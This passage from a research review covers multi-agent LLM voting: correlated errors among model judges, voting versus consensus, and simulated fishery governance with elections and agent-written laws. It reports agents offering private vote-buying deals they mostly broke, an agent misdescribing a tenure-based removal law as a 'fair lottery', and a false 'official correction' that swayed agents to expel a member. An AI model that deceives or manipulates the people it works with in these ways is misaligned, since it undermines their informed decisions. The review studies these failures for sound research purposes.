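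Correlation between voters can also limit a majority's accuracy. Suppose that on 44% of questions all voters give the same answer, which is right 70% of the time, and that on the rest they vote independently with the same accuracy. The correlation between any two voters' accuracy is then 0.44. A majority of nine is right about 81% of the time, compared with 90% if the voters were always independent, and adding more voters cannot raise this above 87%. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) proved that a similar limit holds in a standard statistical model of correlated errors, even with the best possible method of combining the votes.

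### Nine judges that count as two

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The panel answered 1,000 questions from each of four datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two explanations, and in RewardBench, it picks the better of two chatbot replies.

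| Dataset | Average error correlation | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single model | Majority if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The last column comes from a simulation in which each model kept its own error pattern but erred independently of the others, with some allowance for harder questions. The real majority was far less accurate than the simulated one, and the best single model beat the real majority on three of the four datasets.

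That comparison somewhat understates the benefit of voting, because Kohli used the correct answers to identify the best model. Picking one of the nine models at random for MNLI would give an expected accuracy of 67.5%, compared with 72% for the majority. Voting can therefore be useful when nobody knows which model is best, even if it adds little to a model already known to be good.

Unanimity was much weaker evidence of a correct answer than the jury theorem implies. When all nine models agreed on an MNLI answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent voters. Adding more models soon made little difference. An average group of five was worth 1.96 independent votes, and the other four added only 0.22. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors overlapped heavily with those of Claude and GPT-4o, raised the majority's accuracy by 1.3 points.

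These models never saw each other's answers, so conformity during discussion cannot explain the shared errors. Rewording the prompt barely changed the correlation on MNLI, and asking for step-by-step reasoning raised it to 0.456.

### Newer models and larger panels

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models can share more of their remaining errors, and that errors are more correlated between models from the same developer. But using models from different developers is not enough to make their errors independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench questions. Each model was right 91 to 93% of the time, but their average error correlation was 0.56, so their three votes were worth only 1.4 independent votes.

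A higher effective number of votes does not always make a majority more accurate. When Hossain and colleagues added three Gemini models and five small open models to this panel, the effective number of votes rose to 3.8, but the majority's accuracy fell from 93.3% to 91.5%. The small models' errors were more independent but also more frequent. On a dataset about the safety of replies, where the three leading models did less well, the larger panel was more accurate, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

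Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 models counted as only about two votes on Kohli's three language datasets. They also took panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced one or two members with weaker models whose errors overlapped less. The best swaps raised majority accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. An organiser would need questions with known answers to find these swaps.

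The benefit of voting also depends on the task. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the correct answer, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which three models' trading calls had an error correlation of 0.96, making them equivalent to 1.03 independent votes.

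Voting can help even when the models aren't fully independent. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) used three classifiers to identify who was speaking at city council meetings. All three ran on the same model but received different examples or context. The majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, more often than any single classifier, because 24 to 30% of each classifier's errors were not shared by the other two.

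### How many votes to require

A simple majority may be a poor rule when one kind of mistake is worse than another. A committee that approves software for a hospital might require eight votes out of nine, while one that picks ideas for further study might require only two.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, studied this choice using 174,384 votes by 28 models. The models approved or rejected factual claims, solutions to maths problems, computer programs and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. The researchers knew whether each item was good or bad. They scored a voting threshold by the share of good items it rejected plus the share of bad items it accepted, with a weight for how common and harmful bad items were.

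A strict voting threshold gives less protection when agents make the same errors. Suppose five agents each wrongly approve 25% of bad proposals. If their errors are independent, all five agents approve only about 0.1% of bad proposals. If they always err together, all five approve 25%.

The correlation between agents' votes can also differ between good and bad proposals, which can make unanimous approval a warning sign. Suppose nine agents each independently approve a good proposal 75% of the time. All nine approve it 7.5% of the time, and exactly eight do so 22.5% of the time. Most bad proposals get few votes, but one in ten bad proposals has a flaw that no agent can see, so all nine approve it. If good and bad proposals are equally common, a proposal with nine votes is more likely to be bad than good, while one with eight is almost certainly good. Li and Hai describe a less extreme version,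 in which nine votes are still evidence for a proposal, but weaker evidence than eight.

In their data, the average correlation between open models from different families was about the same for good items (0.58) and bad ones (0.60), although the gap was larger for some pairs of models. These are latent correlations, which estimate how closely the hidden scores behind the yes-or-no votes are related, so they should not be used in the formula for effective votes.

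Li and Hai estimated error rates and correlations on half of the items, used them to choose thresholds, and tested the thresholds on the other half. The average loss, multiplied by 100, was 60.25 under simple majority. It fell to 52.50 when they chose thresholds from the agents' error rates and the cost of each mistake, and to 50.77 when they also used the correlations. Most of the gain came from taking costs into account. Allowing for correlation changed the threshold in 41% of cases but reduced the loss by only a further 1.73. The figures do not separate the benefit of allowing for any correlation from the benefit of treating good and bad items differently.

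Asking one model three times and taking the majority answer barely reduced the loss, because the model usually repeated its mistakes. On three tasks, committees of 25 different models did better than committees of three, but they did worse on maths, probably because many of the small models were close to guessing.

### Voting or talking until everyone agrees

Agents can also settle a question by talking until enough of them accept one answer. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared four voting rules with three levels of required agreement. Groups of three agents, all running Llama 3 8B, answered questions from three datasets that mainly test knowledge and three that mainly test reasoning. Under the voting rules, they normally talked for three rounds before voting. The table compares the groups' average scores with those of one agent reasoning step by step.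 It leaves out approval voting.

| Dataset | Main skill | One agent | Voting | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| GPQA | Knowledge | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Reasoning | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| StrategyQA | Reasoning | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| MuSR | Reasoning | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 |

Kaesberg and colleagues recommend consensus for knowledge tasks and voting for reasoning tasks. Voting beat consensus by an average of 13.2 points on the reasoning datasets, but this advantage came almost entirely from murder mysteries (MuSR) and reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0). The two methods were nearly equal on StrategyQA, which requires several steps of reasoning. The advantage of consensus on MMLU and GPQA was no larger than the variation between runs.

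Consensus groups also talked for fewer rounds, 1.42 on average compared with 3.38 for voting groups, so they may have accepted an early answer before considering others. Scores rose by up to 3.3% when every agent drafted an answer before reading the others' answers, which fits the jury theorem's assumption that voters judge independently.

Approval voting failed to produce a decision 59% of the time, because agents often approved every answer and caused a tie. But the GPT-4 agents in the Zurich budget experiment approved few projects, so the number of options agents approve seems to depend heavily on the model and the task.

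The better method may also depend on the model's ability. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *L-MAD*, gave groups of three agents questions about Japanese law, such as whether a guardian may cancel an adult ward's purchase of daily necessities, given an article that exempts such purchases. The table shows average accuracy over three years of questions. The last column gives the best result without debate, which sometimes came from taking the majority answer from three samples of one model.

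| Model | Consensus | Voting | Best without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 88.6% | 85.2% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 88.5% | 84.8% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.2% | 89.4% | 83.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.5% | 68.5% | 73.1% |

Consensus did better than voting with the two larger models and worse with the two smaller ones. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that larger models correct each other's arguments, while smaller ones too readily accept a bad answer. But the gap between the two methods was only about 6 to 11 of the 264 questions, and four models are too few to establish a general effect of size. Debating did not help the weakest or the strongest model.

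In both studies, adding agents tended to raise accuracy slightly, while adding rounds of discussion tended to lower it. Longer discussion gives agents more chances to correct a mistake but also to copy one. A designer with a fixed computing budget might therefore do better to collect more independent answers than to prolong the debate.

### The choice of voting rule

In *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making*, Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) reviewed 52 multi-agent systems and found that most either let one agent decide or used plurality voting. They then built GEDI, a program that counts agents' rankings under different voting rules, and tested ten decision methods on multiple-choice questions. Each group had ten agents running on one model.

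The choice of ranking rule made little difference. On MMLU, GPT-4 groups scored 82.5% under plurality and 81.9% under Borda, instant runoff and three other rules. Picking one agent's ballot at random scored 75.6%. Most rules showed a benefit with only three agents, and most still worked well when up to about three of the ten agents voted at random.

Some of GPT-4's apparent gain from voting may have made up for accuracy lost by asking agents to rank the answers. When agents scored each answer instead, even one agent did much better than with a ranking, and adding agents changed the result only slightly. Ten agents using scores reached 80.7% accuracy.

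Agents that all run on one model often submit similar ballots, so small differences between the rules are unsurprising. Zhao and colleagues did not test groups that mixed models, where the rules might matter more.

### Are human voters more independent?

Human voters also share mistakes, because they may read the same newspaper or follow the same opinion leader. *Bridging Dependence* analyses this source of dependence. Seeing other people's estimates can also make a crowd less diverse and less accurate, according to earlier research cited in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026).

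Kohli compared people with models on the three language datasets, each of which has 100 human answers per question. Ten simulated human voters counted as 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, which implies an error correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. The nine models counted as 2.2 to 2.5. Kohli simulated the human voters by drawing ten answers at random for each question instead of following real people across questions, so the method cannot detect whether two people tend to make the same mistakes.

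A bigger problem is that Kohli treated the most common human answer as correct, so an error that most people shared would count as right. This may make people look more independent than they are, and it could count the models as wrong when they were right. The answer key cannot explain all of the models' correlation, because RewardBench uses a separate key and the correlation there was even higher. But the comparison with people remains uncertain, and it is weak evidence about elections, where voters can campaign, talk to each other and follow parties.

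A group with correlated errors can still perform well if its members are accurate enough. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) cites a forecasting experiment in which the median prediction of 12 models was statistically indistinguishable from that of 925 people. The experiment had only 31 questions, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

### Votes without an answer key

Most political votes don't have a correct answer, as a test question does. In the simulated lake, agents can check whether there are enough fish for everyone, but they cannot look up whether the group has a right to remove Alex. A panel could predict a law's effects perfectly and still pass it when it treats somebody unfairly.

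Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that many collective decisions have no absolutely right answer, and suggest testing how well a vote represents the voters' preferences instead. In such a vote, having the same reason does not make people's votes redundant. If nine residents all want a park, a formula that counted them as two voters would be unjust, because each resident has an interest in the result.

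Nine agents that share a preference because they run on similar models don't have the claim to nine votes that nine people would, unless each agent represents a different person. They may also represent the range of human opinion badly. Li, Yu and Li compared how their 32 models split on each language question with how 100 people did. The models matched the human split only about as well as two to four randomly chosen people would have. A different panel of 32 models, judging whether online comments were toxic, matched it about as well as one or two people would have.

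Even with a close match, the legitimacy of the agents' decision would also depend on whether the people bound by it had a say, agreed to let agents decide, and can challenge or reverse the result.

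## Managing a shared fishery with elected leaders and self-written laws

The lake where agents voted on Alex's removal is a version of GovSim, a simulation in which agents share a common-pool resource, meaning a stock, such as a fishery, that anyone can draw on. Each fisher gains from a bigger catch, but if everyone takes more, the fish run out. Researchers have added elections and binding laws to the original game to compare groups that govern themselves more formally with groups that only talk.

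### How the lake works

GovSim comes from *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024). Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's capacity. If $h_t$ is the stock at the start of month $t$ and $r_{i,t}$ is agent $i$'s catch, the next month's stock is

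$$h_{t+1} = \min\left(100,\; 2\left(h_t - \sum_i r_{i,t}\right)\right)$$

Suppose the lake is full and each agent catches 10 tons. Together they take 50 tons, the remaining 50 double, and the lake is full again. If each catches 12 tons instead, they take 60, and the remaining 40 grow only to 80. If they keep catching 12 tons each, the stock falls to 40 the following month, and they empty the lake in the third month because they want 60. The fishery also collapses permanently if the stock drops below 5 tons.

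Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on the fishery and on two similar problems, a shared pasture and a polluted river. The best model, GPT-4o, made the resource last 12 months in 8 of 15 runs, and most models never did. Many groups took everything in the first month, which gave each agent an average of 20 units instead of the 120 that restraint would have brought over the year.

Removing the discussion from the game increased overuse by 22% among the four most successful models. Adding a sentence about what would happen if everyone took too much extended survival by an average of four months. Piatti and colleagues conclude that models often fail to predict the consequences of their catch. But the sentence also stated how much the group could safely take, so it may have helped because the models no longer had to calculate that amount.

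*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery experiment and again found that large models could sustain the lake's fish stock, while smaller ones failed without the extra sentence. In mixed groups, agents running on a stronger model could lead those on a weaker one to behave like them.

Individual agents now rarely take extremely large catches. In Rehm's experiments with eight newer models, a single agent took more than the whole group's sustainable catch in at most about 1% of harvests. When these groups fail, it is usually because many moderate catches add up to too much.

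### How human groups protect a commons

In 1968, the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that people who share a resource will ruin it unless something forces them to hold back. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected cases in which people had shared a resource without ruining it. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described fishers in Alanya, Turkey, who drew lots for fishing spots each September and moved to the next spot every day, so that everyone had a turn at the best ones. Fishers confronted anyone who took their spot out of turn, so the rule needed few officials to enforce it.

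Ostrom also studied communities that failed. She identified eight principles that long-lasting systems tended to share, including clear limits on who may use the resource, rules that suit local conditions, and cheap ways to settle disputes. Three others are especially useful for comparing the simulations:

| Principle | Original GovSim | Elected leaders | Self-written laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users help make the rules | Informal agreements only | Voters choose a leader's agenda | Any agent can propose a law, and all vote |
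| Someone monitors the users | Every catch is public | The leader reports the catches and could misreport them | Laws can refer to each agent's last catch |
| Penalties start small | Criticism only | Criticism, or defeat at the next election | Fines, catch limits or removal |

Ostrom also ran laboratory experiments with James Walker and Roy Gardner in which groups earned money from a shared resource. Groups did much better when they could talk, and better still when they could also agree on their own penalties. Evidence from human groups therefore suggests that a vote works best as part of a wider system of monitoring and enforcement.

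### Electing a leader

Faulkner and colleagues added elections but no enforcement, so agents could ignore the winner's agenda. They gave the candidates personas based on social value orientation, a psychological measure of how much people care about others' results relative to their own. Altruistic candidates put the group first even when it hurts them, and prosocial ones want everyone to do well. Individualistic candidates care only about themselves, and competitive ones also want to beat the others.

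In a group of eight, four candidates drafted agendas and four voters chose among them by plurality. All eight then fished. The remaining stock grew by a random factor between 1 and 3, and the process repeated for up to six cycles. Other groups had either a permanent appointed leader or no leader.

For runs in which agents were prompted to be honest, the table shows how often the lake survived all six cycles, followed by the group's average total catch in tons. A group that empties the full lake at once catches 100 tons.

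| Model and group size | Elected leader | Appointed leader (average) | Appointed prosocial leader | No leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 8 agents | 63%, 179 | 53%, 167 | 90%, 221 | 0%, 118 |
| GPT-4.1, 8 agents | 80%, 178 | 57%, 151 | 100%, 173 | 30%, 153 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 8 agents | 93%, 213 | 72%, 190 | 100%, 224 | 90%, 114 |
| GPT-4.1, 20 agents | 90%, 161 | 47%, 131 | 100%, 173 | 0%, 100 |

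Voters generally preferred altruistic and prosocial candidates, and competitive ones often received no votes. This was sensible, because groups with an appointed competitive leader almost always emptied the lake in the first cycle. An election can therefore protect a group from a bad leader, but a good appointed leader usually did at least as well. Faulkner and colleagues ran each test with and without a prompt that allowed deception, for a total of eight comparisons. Groups with an appointed prosocial leader caught more than groups with elections in seven of them, although sometimes by very little.

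The reported benefits of elections depend partly on how one averages the results. Faulkner and colleagues state that elected leadership raised the total catch by 55.4% and survival time by 128.6% compared with having no leader. Averaging the results across the eight tests before comparing them gives gains of about 43% in catch and 58% in survival time. Averaging the percentage gains from each test instead gives 45% and 122%. The survival gain is much larger by this method because some leaderless groups lasted only one cycle, so any improvement was a large percentage. With Gemini, leaderless groups survived nearly as often as groups with elections, and the main benefit of elections was a larger catch.

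The groups also differed in their personas. Leaderless groups had only neutral personas, while groups with elections included four candidates with distinct characters, who kept fishing if they lost. With GPT-4o and the honest prompt, altruistic candidates caught about 3 to 5 tons per cycle, less than the average sustainable share of 6.25, so they helped preserve the lake even when they lost. Competitive candidates caught about 11 tons. A fairer test would use the same eight personas in every group and remove only the vote.

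### Managers who stay in office

Elections can also remove a leader who performs badly, but agents rarely replaced their leaders in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses a game in which each of five agents receives 20 tokens per round and chooses how many to put in a common pot. The game multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among the agents. Each token in the pot returns 0.32 tokens to its contributor, so an agent earns most by giving nothing, although the group earns most if everyone gives everything.

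Every five rounds the agents elect a manager by plurality, and the incumbent can run again and vote for itself. The manager sees what each agent contributed and can fine or reward the others. Groups running on a single model held 27 elections and never replaced the first manager they elected. Groups that mixed models changed manager in 4 of 48 elections, each time between Grok and Claude.

Seyedin and colleagues attribute this to a divided opposition. If the incumbent gets two of the five votes and three rivals get one each, the incumbent wins even though most agents voted for someone else. Instant runoff might produce a different winner, but the researchers tested only plurality voting.

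Keeping the same manager may have been reasonable. In single-model groups, every candidate ran on the same model, so voters had little reason to expect a rival to do better. In mixed groups with an elected manager, agents contributed something 99 to 100% of the time, so they had little to complain about. Faulkner and colleagues provide better evidence that agents can reject a bad leader, because their candidates really differed. To show that agents would also remove a bad manager from office, an experiment would have to start with one. Seyedin and colleagues also ran few trials and did not estimate how much the results vary.

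Paying the manager led more agents to seek votes through private deals. Claude and Qwen agents already offered such deals when the job was unpaid. When it paid 5 tokens per round, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok agents offered them too, while GPT-4o agents never did. Agents kept only 18% of the deals that the researchers could follow to the end.

### Laws that agents write in Python

Rehm let agents pass laws that bind each other. In each round, an agent can propose a law written in Python. The law can set catch limits and fines, move fish between savings accounts and a shared treasury, or remove members. It cannot create fish, because all transfers must add up to zero. The law is tested on a copy of the game, and if the test finds an error, the agent that proposed it gets two chances to fix the law before the others vote.

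Agents that write laws as code can design institutions the researcher did not plan. They proposed progressive taxes and payments to members who could not support themselves. Some laws were less useful, such as one that set fish thresholds for letting the population grow, although the game has no population growth.

An agent that catches fewer than the seven fish it needs uses its savings, and when these run out it starves and leaves the game for good. Rehm tested three lakes, each with and without self-written laws:

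| Lake | Capacity | Sustainable catch | Needed by five agents | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | Stays at 100 | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Tight | Falls to 65 | 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal | Falls to 56 | 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

A run succeeds if the lake lasts 12 rounds and nobody starves. Members the group removes do not count as starved. Each percentage comes from 40 runs, five with each of eight models. In the tight lake, all five agents can survive if they save enough of the early surplus, but in the fatal lake the catch alone cannot feed everyone.

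The improvement in the plentiful lake is promising but uncertain. Rehm compared matched pairs of runs and found 12 pairs in which only the group with laws succeeded and 3 in which only the group without laws did (p = .035). But Rehm made six such comparisons, which makes it more likely that one would look significant by chance, and correcting for this raises the p-value to .211. The effect also varied by model. With laws, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from no successes in five runs to four, while Mistral Small 4 fell from three to one.

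### Proposals to remove members

If the fatal lake holds 56 fish and five agents take 7 each, the remaining 21 double to 42. After another catch of 35, the remaining 7 double to 14, enough for only two agents. Four agents would take 28 in the first round, and the remaining 28 would double back to 56. Removing one member early enough could therefore save the other four.

Agents often proposed removing someone but hardly ever voted for it. The table covers laws from all three lakes:

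| Type of law | Share of 2,171 proposals | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Catch limits | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Removal, with the victim named in the preview | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Removal that would not happen yet | 4.5% | 7.1% |

In the fatal lake, the preview listed agents who would be removed under 118 proposed laws, and 91 of these laws would have removed at least two agents at once. Only one of the 91 passed. Agents due for removal voted yes 6% of the time, and those who would have stayed voted yes 18% of the time.

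About 98% of removal laws contained no names and instead selected agents by a rule, such as their position in a list. An agent might not realize that its own law had selected it for removal until it saw the preview. Agents on Qwen 3.5 122B voted for removal laws they had written 85% of the time when the preview named another agent and 3% of the time when it named them.

The only successful run with laws in the fatal lake was the one in which Luke's emergency cap removed four agents, including Luke, and left one in a lake that could feed four when full. Luke described the law as a fair lottery, but its code ranked members by how long they had been active. The voters could not have noticed the mismatch, because they saw only a one-sentence summary and a list of effects.

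### Reasoning, a dictator and a treasury

Rehm tried three changes to the fatal lake. One let the models reason at length before they proposed laws and made decisions. Another let a single agent pass laws without a vote. The third gave the community a treasury of 100 fish, which agents could share out only by passing a law.

| Version | Success | Removal laws passed | Average number left in runs that lasted 12 rounds |
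|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary majority vote | 2.5% | 5 of 147 | 1.8 |
| Extended reasoning | 27.5% | 47 of 156 | 2.2 |
| Dictator | 15.0% | 32 of 32 | 1.7 |
| Treasury | 27.5% | 5 of 49 | 4.3 |

Extended reasoning and the treasury had the same success rate, but all 11 successful groups with extended reasoning had removed members, while 10 of the 11 successful groups with the treasury kept all five agents.

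Reasoning barely changed the number of removal proposals but made them much more likely to pass. Much of this increase came from GPT-5.4 Nano, whose agents passed 29 removal laws with reasoning and proposed none without it. The groups that lasted kept only about two members on average, so they often lost more agents than the lake's size required.

The treasury made it possible to feed everyone. Once the lake has shrunk, five agents together are seven fish short each round, and 100 fish can cover that for 14 rounds. Even so, 29 of the 40 groups failed, and all the successes came from three models. Groups with enough fish in store still failed if they overfished or did not pass a suitable law for sharing the fish.

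Under a dictator, every removal law took effect, but 34 of 40 runs still failed, so the vote was not the only obstacle. Dictators also passed few laws of any kind, 3.3 per run compared with 10.6 in the groups with extended reasoning. A dictator that reasoned at length might have done better, but Rehm did not test one.

Some groups probably acted too late. Across the fatal-lake experiments, all seven groups that removed a member within the first three rounds succeeded, but only one of the six that first did so in the seventh round or later succeeded. These numbers are small, and groups that were already doing well may have passed laws sooner.

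### Is it a failure to keep everyone?

Rehm calls the vote a bottleneck because agents rejected laws that could have saved the community. A good argument for this view is that no agent reached the end in 30 of the 40 ordinary fatal-lake runs with laws. If removing one member would have saved four others, refusing to remove anyone did not protect that member in those runs.

But Rehm's measure of success may make refusal look worse than it is. It counts a group as a success if it expels four agents and feeds the fifth, but as a failure if one agent starves and four survive. This makes sense only if expulsion is much less harmful than starvation, and the game has no rule for what happens to an agent after it leaves. If the agent can find other work, expulsion may be a reasonable way to save the lake. If it dies, expelling it means killing one member to save the others, which is wrong on some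 moral views even when it saves more lives.

Rehm tested this distinction by adding notes to the ballot on Alex or another member. Voters approved the removal of a peer 50% of the time without a note, 51% when a note stated that the removed agent would take up a different profession, and 40% when it stated that the agent would not survive for long. The prospect of the agent's death therefore lowered approval, but by less than one might expect if these votes reflected a firm objection to killing.

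The game also rules out most of the solutions that people would try first. If five agents share 28 fish equally, each gets 5.6 and starves, because an agent needs at least seven to survive. Real fishers can eat less for a while, buy food, take another job or ask a neighbouring village for help, and a community that expelled members before trying these would be governing badly.

A no vote can also be a sensible response to a bad law. An agent might accept a lottery that removes one member but reject a law that removes three by their position in a list. To test whether agents object to expulsion itself, a researcher could propose a fair lottery to remove one member early on, and state clearly what happens to the loser.

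### Removing someone later

Rehm also tested why agents passed some removal laws when they usually rejected them. The test used a law from one of the games that limits catches and removes any agent that cannot meet its needs once the stock falls to a certain threshold. In one version, the threshold was just above the current stock, so the law would take effect at once and the preview named the agent it would remove. In the other, the threshold was 10 fish, so the law would change nothing yet and the preview named nobody. Agents approved the immediate removal on 8.3% of ballots and the deferred one on 54.7%.

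The two laws differ somewhat, though. A stock of 10 fish can feed only one agent, so the deferred version applies only in an extreme emergency. A voter can reasonably accept a removal then and reject one today. A deferred removal may also never happen. In the full games, a removal followed 28 of the 31 passed laws that named a victim, but only 24 of the 66 that deferred the removal.

Rehm compared each version with a matching law that helped the selected agent instead of removing it. When the effect was immediate, voters approved the helpful law 52 percentage points more often than the removal law. When the effect was deferred, the difference fell to 8 points, and in the fatal lake it disappeared. Deferral therefore reduced the agents' resistance to removing someone, beyond any general preference for laws that take effect later.

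A further experiment varied the date of the removal and the naming of the victim separately. In the version with immediate removal and no name, the preview stated only that the law would remove one agent. The table shows how often voters approved each law.

| What the ballot showed | Removing another agent | Removing the voter |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate removal, victim named | 14.8% | 3.8% |
| Immediate removal, no name | 16.0% | 14.0% |
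| Deferred removal, victim named | 50.6% | 15.3% |
| Deferred removal, no name | 56.1% | 53.8% |

Timing had a bigger effect than naming overall, but the last two rows are the best evidence that the ballot's wording matters. Both used the same law and lake, and differed only in whether the ballot had a line naming the agent that the law would remove if the stock fell. Adding this line cut the agents' approval of their own removal from 54% to 15%, while their approval of another agent's removal changed much less. Even without the line, a careful voter could have identified the agent, because the ballot listed every agent's last catch and only one had caught too little.

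Most voters noticed the removal, but many seem to have missed that the law would apply to them. In the main test, about two-thirds of voters on the deferred law mentioned the removal in their reasons, and this rose to 80% when they saw the full code instead of a summary. Seeing the code also made voters more cautious. Approval fell from 74% to 35% for the deferred removal and from 12% to 4% for the immediate one, but the gap between the two remained large.

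Votes varied widely between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected the immediate removal on all 60 ballots and approved the deferred removal on all 60, while GPT-5.4 Nano rejected both almost every time.

Voters do not always reject a law that names a victim, either. On the simpler ballot that Rehm used for Alex, which immediately removed one named agent and did nothing else, voters approved removing a peer half the time, compared with about 14% for the law from the game log. Voters on the simpler ballot read an explanation of how many agents the lake could feed, and half of them used extended reasoning, so several differences could explain the gap. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat 8% as the normal level of support for removing a named agent.

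### Notes about duty, death and due process

The notes about duty and self-interest that changed the vote on Alex also affected votes on other members, but differently. The table gives the average approval across the three levels of scarcity.

| Note before the ballot | Removing another agent | Removing the voter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 15% |
| Communal duty | 56% | 51% |
| Self-interest | 63% | 1% |
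| The removed agent will not survive for long | 40% | 8% |
| Removal requires evidence of a violation and a warning | 23% | 5% |

The communal note made agents much more willing to leave but only slightly more willing to expel someone else. The self-interest note made them protect themselves and sacrifice others. Scarcity also mattered, since agents without a note accepted their own removal only 4% of the time when fish were plentiful, far less often than in the fatal lake.

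Rehm points out that the due-process note reduced support for removing a peer more than the warning of death did. The note permits removal only after a documented violation and an earlier warning, and the proposed law met neither condition. An agent that followed the note had to treat the law as forbidden, whereas an agent given the warning of death could still choose. The larger drop in support therefore does not show that agents value procedure above life.

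Under every note, agents reported an ethical concern on more than 90% of ballots, often while voting for removal. So a designer could not rely on agents' expressions of concern to prevent harmful laws.

False information can have an even larger effect. In an exploratory test on Qwen 3.5 Flash, Rehm searched for a message that would persuade agents to remove a member from a lake with plenty of fish. The chosen message was framed as an official correction and falsely stated that there was a fatal shortage, that the member had agreed to go and that support would be available afterwards. Approval rose from 3 of 40 ballots to 37 of 40. A yes vote would be easier to defend if the claims were true, so the agents' weakness was how readily they trusted the message.

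### What voters need to know

Given these results, whoever writes the ballot has a great deal of power. In one game run on Qwen 3.5 122B, the preview of a proposed law showed a catch limit of seven for each agent and listed all five as active members. The law passed 5 to 0. The preview was accurate but covered only the law's effects at the time of the vote. The law also contained a condition that checked every round whether each agent could still meet its needs, and two rounds later four of the five agents were out of the game.

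A better preview would simulate each law under several possible futures, including a shrinking lake, and list who would have to leave in each. Rehm's added line is a simple version of this, and it changed many votes. Nobody has tested whether fuller previews would help a community survive. They might make it harder to pass a necessary law, since agents are so reluctant to approve their own removal.

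People may also choose fairer general rules when they vote before knowing whom the rules will affect, because they cannot tailor them to themselves. The US Constitution similarly forbids laws that single out a person for punishment without a trial. But this argument requires voters to understand that they could be the ones who lose. Agents that approve a removal law and then reject it when they see their own names have not accepted that risk.

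Wording affects people too. In an American survey reported by Donald Rugg in 1941, 54% of those with an opinion said yes when asked whether to forbid public speeches against democracy, but 75% said no when asked whether to allow them, though the two answers mean nearly the same thing. In a 2015 survey experiment, Craig Burnett and Vladimir Kogan found that describing the same ballot measure differently could change support for it, but much less so when voters also saw campaign arguments and endorsements. Rehm's test ballots came without a debate, so discussion might also make agents less sensitive to wording. No people voted on the same ballots, so it is unclear whether wording sways agents more than it sways people.

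Ancient Athens had a procedure that dealt with part of the problem. Once a year, citizens voted, without naming anyone, on whether to hold an ostracism, which would exile someone for ten years. If the vote passed, they met again about two months later and wrote the name of the person they wanted to exile on a piece of pottery. In Rehm's game, a deferred removal law needs only the first kind of vote, and the software then removes whoever meets the condition.

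## Simulated towns and assemblies that write their own constitutions

In Rehm's fishery, agents made laws about a single problem, and a game lasted at most 12 rounds. Other researchers have let agents live together for longer with no fixed problem, and have given them a constitution they can amend. This is closer to ordinary politics, because the agents have to decide what needs a law. The results are also harder to judge, because there is no measure like the fish stock to show whether the laws worked.

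An early example is Project Sid, which the company Altera ran in the video game Minecraft in 2024. *Guardrails Between Agents* reports that it put up to about 1,000 agents in one world, where they specialised in different jobs, took part in taxation and spread a religion. The runs lasted only four hours, and the agents' votes could not permanently change the world.

### Five towns with the same constitution

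*Emergence World* ran five towns for 15 days each, with ten agents per town. Four towns each ran on a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed all four. Agents die if they run out of energy, and recharging costs credits. They earn credits by presenting their achievements to the other agents, who vote on which of them deserves a grant. They can also steal credits, punch each other and burn buildings. The agents' instructions describe these acts as crimes, but the software allows them.

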